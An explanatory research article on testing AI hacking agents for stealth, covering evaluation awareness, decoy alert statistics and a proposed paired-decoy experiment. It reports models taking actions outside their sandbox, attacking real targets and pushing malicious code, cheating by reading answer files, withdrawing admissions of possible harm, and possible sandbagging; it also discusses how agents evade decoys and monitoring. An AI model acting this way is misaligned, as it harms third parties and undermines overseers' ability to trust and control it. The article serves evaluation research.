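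O'Rahilly told *Wired* that Anthropic had added examples of respecting boundaries to the training, and that this could be a driving factor in the improvement. The newer models might also be better at noticing that the bait is artificial. O'Rahilly said that other experiments suggest Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. If so, and if Claude recognizes the test, Siren's results would overstate how often it misbehaves. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test and so looks safer than it is.

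Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident has the same ambiguity. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of the test.

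In Siren, models made 68 to 96% fewer attempts to reach outside the sandbox when the prompt described it and its limits and instructed them to stop and report if they lacked permission. This result is useful whichever explanation is right, because a clear rule gives a model a reason to stay inside whether or not it suspects a test.

### Is stated awareness a reliable measure?

A model's statements about its situation are weak evidence of what it believes. After reviewing 141,006 runs in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three of the four incidents and wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic thought this claim was too strong, because it was based on what Claude said it believed.

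The wording of a question can change a model's answer. Researchers paused copies of the Mythos 5 transcript at various points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when they described the answer as a private note its operators wouldn't read. When it acknowledged possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgment 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

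A model may behave the same way even after it changes what it says about its target. The researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that its target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, yet it still took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

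The internal research model responded differently. In replays from the point where it recognized a real company, it backed off 5.5% of the time. It backed off every time when the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, and never when the sentence said that the internet was simulated. This is evidence against a general claim that reasoning and behavior are "decoupled", although such blunt sentences may have acted more like instructions than like the model's own doubts. Honeyquest had no comparable experiment.

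A model's silence about whether its surroundings are real is also hard to interpret. Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language to examine 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had explicitly called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's description suggested that the environment was real, although the model had not written this nearby. This may reflect unspoken doubt, but the tool can invent explanations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

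Counts of stated awareness can also rise for unimportant reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and changes in their phrasing, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Counts may also understate awareness. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, expects more capable models to get better at concealing their awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

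Stated awareness is therefore most useful as a reason to look more closely at a run. It shows that the model considered that it might be in a test, but not that this thought caused what it did next. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. Evaluators should be equally careful with good behavior, because an agent that writes "this must be a test" and leaves a fake password alone may not have suspected the password at all.

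Testers could measure the two beliefs separately by adapting Anthropic's method. They could copy a run when the agent encounters a decoy, ask one copy whether the asset is fake and another whether the network is a test, and let the original continue. The answers would still depend on how the questions are worded, so testers would need to ask the same questions about a matching real asset.

Researchers could vary the decoy and the signs of a test independently. For example, two networks could contain the same decoy and the same real password, but one could have a tester's name in its settings and the other a plausible company's name. If agents avoided the decoy but not the real password in both networks, they could probably recognize the decoy. If they avoided the decoy only in the network with the tester's name, their caution would depend on knowing about the test and might disappear in a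 real company. If they also avoided the real password in that network, they would be showing general caution in tests, with no sign that they had recognized the decoy.

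## Can decoy alerts understate how stealthy a model is?

Decoy alerts can understate a model's stealth, because the number an agent sets off depends on its instructions, its knowledge of decoys and whether it tries to avoid detection, as well as on its skill. Alerts can also overstate stealth if the test's decoys are cruder than a real defender's. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of either error.

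### The chance of at least one alert

For an agent to trip a decoy, it has to encounter the decoy, with probability *e*, and then touch it, with probability *t*. It trips that decoy with probability *e* × *t* and gets past it with probability 1 − *e* × *t*. If the decoys are independent of one another, the chance of at least one alert in a run is:

*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *e*·*t*)

The symbol Π means "multiply together", here for all the decoys in the network.

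Suppose a network has ten decoys. The agent has a 40% chance of encountering each one (*e* = 0.4) and a 50% chance of touching any it encounters (*t* = 0.5), so it trips any given decoy 20% of the time. It trips none of the ten in about 11% of runs (0.8¹⁰) and sets off at least one alert in the other 89%.

Now suppose an agent recognizes eight of the ten decoys, and *t* falls to 0.05 for those eight. It gets past all ten with probability 0.98⁸ × 0.8², or about 54%, so it still sets off an alert in 46% of runs. The average number of decoys tripped per run falls more steeply than the alert rate, from 2 to 0.56, so testers should report that number too.

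The alert rate also depends heavily on how widely the agent searches. If both agents encountered every decoy, the first would set off an alert in 99.9% of runs and the discerning one in 83%. But an agent that recognizes no decoys and encounters only 12% of them would set off an alert in 46% of runs, the same as the discerning agent in the original example. Testers couldn't tell these two agents apart from the alert rate alone.

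The formula assumes that tripping or missing one decoy doesn't change the chance of tripping another, which will often be wrong. An agent tends to encounter decoys in the same folder together or not at all, and if it suspects one, it may become wary of the rest. Suppose an agent trips each decoy 40% of the time in half of its runs and avoids them all in the other half. It still trips each decoy 20% of the time on average, but it sets off at least one alert in only 50% of runs instead of 89%. The formula is therefore useful for seeing what affects an alert rate, but testers can't safely use it to infer from an alert rate how many decoys an agent recognized.

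### When alerts understate stealth

An agent with no instructions to stay hidden has little reason to avoid a decoy. In Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, the agents had to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research part of a fictional company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the institute gave them this objective "and nothing else". An attacker in a real company would normally also want to stay unnoticed.

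No published experiment appears to have varied only the instruction to be stealthy, so its effect is still conjecture. The nearest evidence concerns cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed any tool, the second required a legitimate solution, and the harshest included a notice that the test was monitored, a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. Models cheated or tried to in 33.0% of attempts with the neutral prompt and 8.5% with the harshest.

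Stating a consequence can therefore change how models behave in a hacking test. But the harshest prompt added a threat, a list and a mention of monitoring together, so the threat may not explain the whole effect. Four models also cheated more under that prompt. Avoiding decoys is also harder than avoiding cheating, because a model told not to set off alerts still has to work out which assets are fake, while one told not to search for published solutions knows exactly what not to do.

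There is better evidence that agents recognize decoys less often without a list of known fingerprints. In the Rouxii experiment, explaining the fingerprints raised recognition from 19% to 97%, so a test that doesn't explain them to the agent may understate what a well-prepared attacker's agent could do.

Suppose again that there are ten decoys and *e* = 0.4, and that an agent leaves alone every decoy it recognizes and touches half of the others it encounters. By the formula, an agent that recognizes 19% of decoys would set off an alert in 83% of runs, while one that recognizes 97% would do so in 6%. This is close to the largest effect one could expect, because it assumes that the decoys have published fingerprints and that the agent always avoids decoys it recognizes. Rouxii measured verdicts, so whether its informed agents would have left the honeypots alone in a live attack is conjecture.

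An agent may also set off alerts because it thinks the test doesn't matter. Recent models often consider that they might be in a test, and UK AISI warns that an agent that believes this may no longer behave as it would in ordinary use. There is evidence for these points, but the idea that the belief makes agents careless about decoys is a guess. An agent that suspects a test might equally become more careful because it expects to be graded.

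The most troubling possibility is that a model trips decoys on purpose to look weak. Deliberate underperformance in a test is called sandbagging, and UK AISI describes it as particularly concerning and an active area of research. No published case appears to show an agent doing this with decoys. The agent would have to recognize the decoy, believe that it benefits from looking clumsy, and know or guess that the testers are counting alerts, since setting one off wouldn't make it look weaker in a range that scores only the attack.

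Sandbagging could also bias the count in the opposite direction. To appear incapable, a model can give up before it has seen most of the decoys. If quitting early cut *e* from 0.4 to 0.1 in the first example, the alert rate would fall from 89% to 40%. The model would then look like a weak and quiet attacker, and testers who attributed the low alert rate to stealth would be wrong.

### When alerts overstate stealth

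An agent that avoids crude decoys may not avoid realistic ones. In Honeyval, a warned agent detected the crudest honeypots far more often than the most realistic one. Suppose an agent in a network of ten crude decoys encounters each with probability 0.4 and touches 5% of those it encounters. It would set off at least one alert in 18% of runs. If a real defender's decoys were realistic enough that the same agent touched 50% of those it encountered, it would set off at least one alert in 89% of runs.

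Honeyval supports only part of this argument, because it measured what the agent said about imitation web applications. Nobody has shown that the same gap appears between crude and realistic honeytokens in a company network, or that it appears in what agents do as well as in what they say.

A tidy test network may make the problem worse. Zorz notes that Zero Energy had no real users and no legacy clutter. In such a network, an abandoned-looking account would stand out, and an agent could reject it without giving up anything useful. In a real company with hundreds of abandoned accounts, an agent that rejected them all would miss many working passwords. This is an inference from how false alarms behave and needs testing.

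Mistakes in building the network can have a similar effect. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. If the institute had put decoys on those machines, agents could have bypassed every decoy without recognizing any. The attack would then have triggered no alerts, but only because *e* was close to zero.

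### From an alert to being caught

Even an accurate count of alerts shows only that a defender had a chance to react. In August 2026, CISA published the results of simulated attacks on two organisations, which its human testers carried out at the same time using the same methods. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation caught the first piece of malicious software and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The testers read that organisation's security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

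In *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026), the organisation that reacted was a water utility and the one that didn't was a government body. The attackers and their methods were the same, so most of the difference probably came from the defenders. A stealth score therefore describes how stealthy a model is against a particular defence. Decoy alerts should be harder to overlook than most alerts, but someone still has to act on them.

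Decoys also test only part of stealth. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacking agents to vary their methods, keep their activity below what monitoring software treats as abnormal, and blend in with the legitimate AI agents that companies already run. An agent could do all of this well and still set off an alert by opening a fake password file. Another might recognize every decoy but get caught by ordinary security software because of its other activity. Testers therefore need to report decoy alerts alongside other kinds of detection.

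### What official range tests report about detection

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has known about this gap since at least February 2025. In a talk published that month, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of capture-the-flag exercises. The institute was already designing ranges with defensive tools. Yet in a 2026 comparison of open-weight and leading closed models, AISI still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for alerts.

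Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine. But it had no security operations centre, the team that watches alerts in a large company, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't mention decoys or alerts. Zorz's summary of the technical report and its many caveats gives no decoy or alert figures either.

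The institute may still have recorded something, because endpoint protection normally keeps its own logs. But the two models' success in Zero Energy doesn't show whether a decoy would have exposed them. Even if the network had contained decoys and GPT-6.2 Astra had tripped none in its 12 runs, its true alert rate could still have been as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Evaluators may now be better able to collect the missing data. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after an incident in which its agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute has since introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations. The monitoring is meant to keep agents under control, but a system that follows each action could presumably also log when an agent encounters or touches a decoy.

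OpenAI lists monitoring of complete transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, among its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. Testers would need transcripts like these to distinguish encountering a decoy from tripping it. No major AI company appears to have published a decoy or alert rate from its own test networks.

Irregular, an outside contractor, has a set of narrowly defined hacking challenges that cover evasion, simulated network attacks and vulnerability research. Its headline results don't include a decoy rate or make clear whether any challenge involved spotting a decoy.

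*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consulting firm Booz Allen, ranks models with a "Cyber Weapon Index". The index divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of a company's Windows domain, but staying undetected is not one of the stages.

This leaves Tracebit and a few independent or academic researchers as the main sources of figures on decoy contacts. Tracebit compares each new kind of decoy with a control network that has none, using the same model, provider, prompt and time limit. That is a sound way to test whether decoys slow an attack, but it can't show whether agents tell fake assets from real ones, because the control has no working asset in the decoy's place.

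### A test that could separate the explanations

The most important addition would be to pair every decoy with a similar real asset. For example, a fake cloud key in a backup folder could be paired with a working key in a similar folder. Testers should choose at random, for each run, which of the two is fake. Over many runs, the decoys and real assets would then have the same names and locations, so a tempting name or convenient location couldn't explain why agents treat them differently.

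The harness should log an encounter whenever the name or contents of either asset reach the model, and a touch whenever the agent uses it. Testers can then compare how often agents touch the decoys and the twins they have seen. Alert counts don't allow this comparison because real assets don't set off decoy alerts.

The runs should differ in three ways:

- The agent either does or doesn't get a warning that decoys may be present.
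- The agent either does or doesn't get a list of known fingerprints.
- The agent either has no instruction about stealth, or has to stay unseen and loses points for each alert.

Agents need to know in advance that they lose points for triggering alerts. Deducting points is better than ending the run at the first alert, because a run that ends there provides no data on later decoys. The deduction should be large enough to matter, but small enough that an agent would still use an asset it is fairly sure is real.

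Combining the three choices gives eight groups. Results from the groups that get the list of fingerprints without a separate warning will be hard to interpret, because the list is itself a kind of warning. The table shows how testers might read the main patterns.

| What agents do | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Touch decoys and twins equally often in every group | They can't tell them apart |
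| Touch fewer decoys, but as many twins, only when alerts cost points | They could tell them apart but had no reason to act on it |
| Touch fewer decoys, but as many twins, only with the fingerprints | They lacked knowledge that an attacker could easily supply |
| Touch fewer decoys and fewer twins | They became more cautious about everything |
| Touch decoys more often than twins | They may be tripping decoys on purpose |

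The second and third patterns would mean that an ordinary test, with no penalty and no fingerprints, had understated the model's stealth.

The last pattern would be the best available sign that a model is sandbagging by tripping decoys on purpose. To do that, it has to identify the decoys first, and a model that can't should touch the twins just as often. The pattern wouldn't prove sandbagging, because a decoy's contents might be more attractive than its twin's, even with the names and locations swapped. A model that underperforms by giving up early wouldn't show the pattern at all, so testers would have to compare its progress on the attack with what it achieves under stronger elicitation.

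Testers would include both crude and realistic decoys to find out whether alerts overstate stealth. If agents avoid only the crude ones, a low alert rate reflects the quality of the decoys more than the model's stealth.

After each run, testers should check what the agent suspected by asking copies of the model about each asset, including the twins, and about the network as a whole. Asking the agent itself during the run could plant the suspicion they are trying to measure.

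Evaluators should also search the transcripts for suspicion that the agent expressed unprompted. Kouremetis's procedure for finding cheating would suit this. A language model assessed each transcript, a program searched for patterns the model had missed, the model reassessed any transcripts on which the two disagreed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

In the same study, models read answer files and searched the software that ran the exercise. An agent that did this in a decoy test could find the testers' list of decoys and avoid them all without having to recognize any. Testers should read the transcripts to find such runs, then exclude them or report them separately.

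Ghifiardi is a useful model for the basic procedure, though on a much smaller scale. The protocol was fixed before the first measured run, and the analysis kept failures and timeouts instead of replacing them. The three sessions in each trial shared a task and a random seed, which makes comparisons between conditions more precise. The system also logged each use of the fake key directly, so nobody had to infer it from a failed attack.

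### How many runs it would take

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference testers want to detect. The table gives the number of independent encounters needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

| Touch rates to tell apart | Encounters per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 23 |
| 80% and 60% | 82 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 |

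If the agent encounters a decoy exactly once in every run, distinguishing an 80% rate from a 60% rate takes about 82 runs per group. If agents encounter the decoy in only 40% of runs, it takes about 205 runs per group, because the other runs provide no information about what the agent would have done. Placing the decoy on the agent's path is therefore an easy way to get more information from the same number of runs.

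Adding decoys to each run also helps, but less than it might seem, because an agent that is cautious or careless with one decoy tends to treat the others in that run the same way. If touches within a run had a correlation of 0.3, four encounters in one run would provide about as much information as two independent ones, and testers would need about 39 runs per group instead of 82.

Published tests are mostly smaller than this. Tracebit runs each technique 10 times on every model. With groups of that size, even the difference between 10 touches out of 10 and 6 out of 10 wouldn't be statistically significant (p = 0.09). Ten runs can still reveal a very large effect, such as an attack that nearly always succeeds without decoys and nearly always fails with them. Ghifiardi's 19 trips in 20 sessions are compatible with a true rate from 76% to 99%.

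When testing all three changes, testers can measure the average effect of a penalty by comparing all the runs that had one with all the runs that didn't, whatever else the prompt contained. With one decoy encounter per run, 21 runs in each of the eight groups (168 in total) would be enough to tell 80% from 60%, rather than 82 in each.

But a penalty for triggering alerts may affect only agents that know the decoys' fingerprints, and averages could hide that. Suppose agents touch decoys 60% of the time when they have both the fingerprints and the penalty, and 80% of the time otherwise. Detecting that combined effect would take about 142 runs in each of the four groups, or 568 in all.

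A government institute or a large AI company can afford such a test. Zorz reports that the median run in Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, 168 runs would cost about $28,000 with the newer model and $72,000 with the older one, and 568 runs with the newer model would cost about $95,000. These figures exclude the cost of building the network and checking the transcripts.

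Testing on a simpler network would be quicker. Tracebit can run 120 copies of its simulated company at once, so it could finish 568 runs in five batches. An agent needs 15 to 20 minutes to take over one copy completely when there are no decoys.
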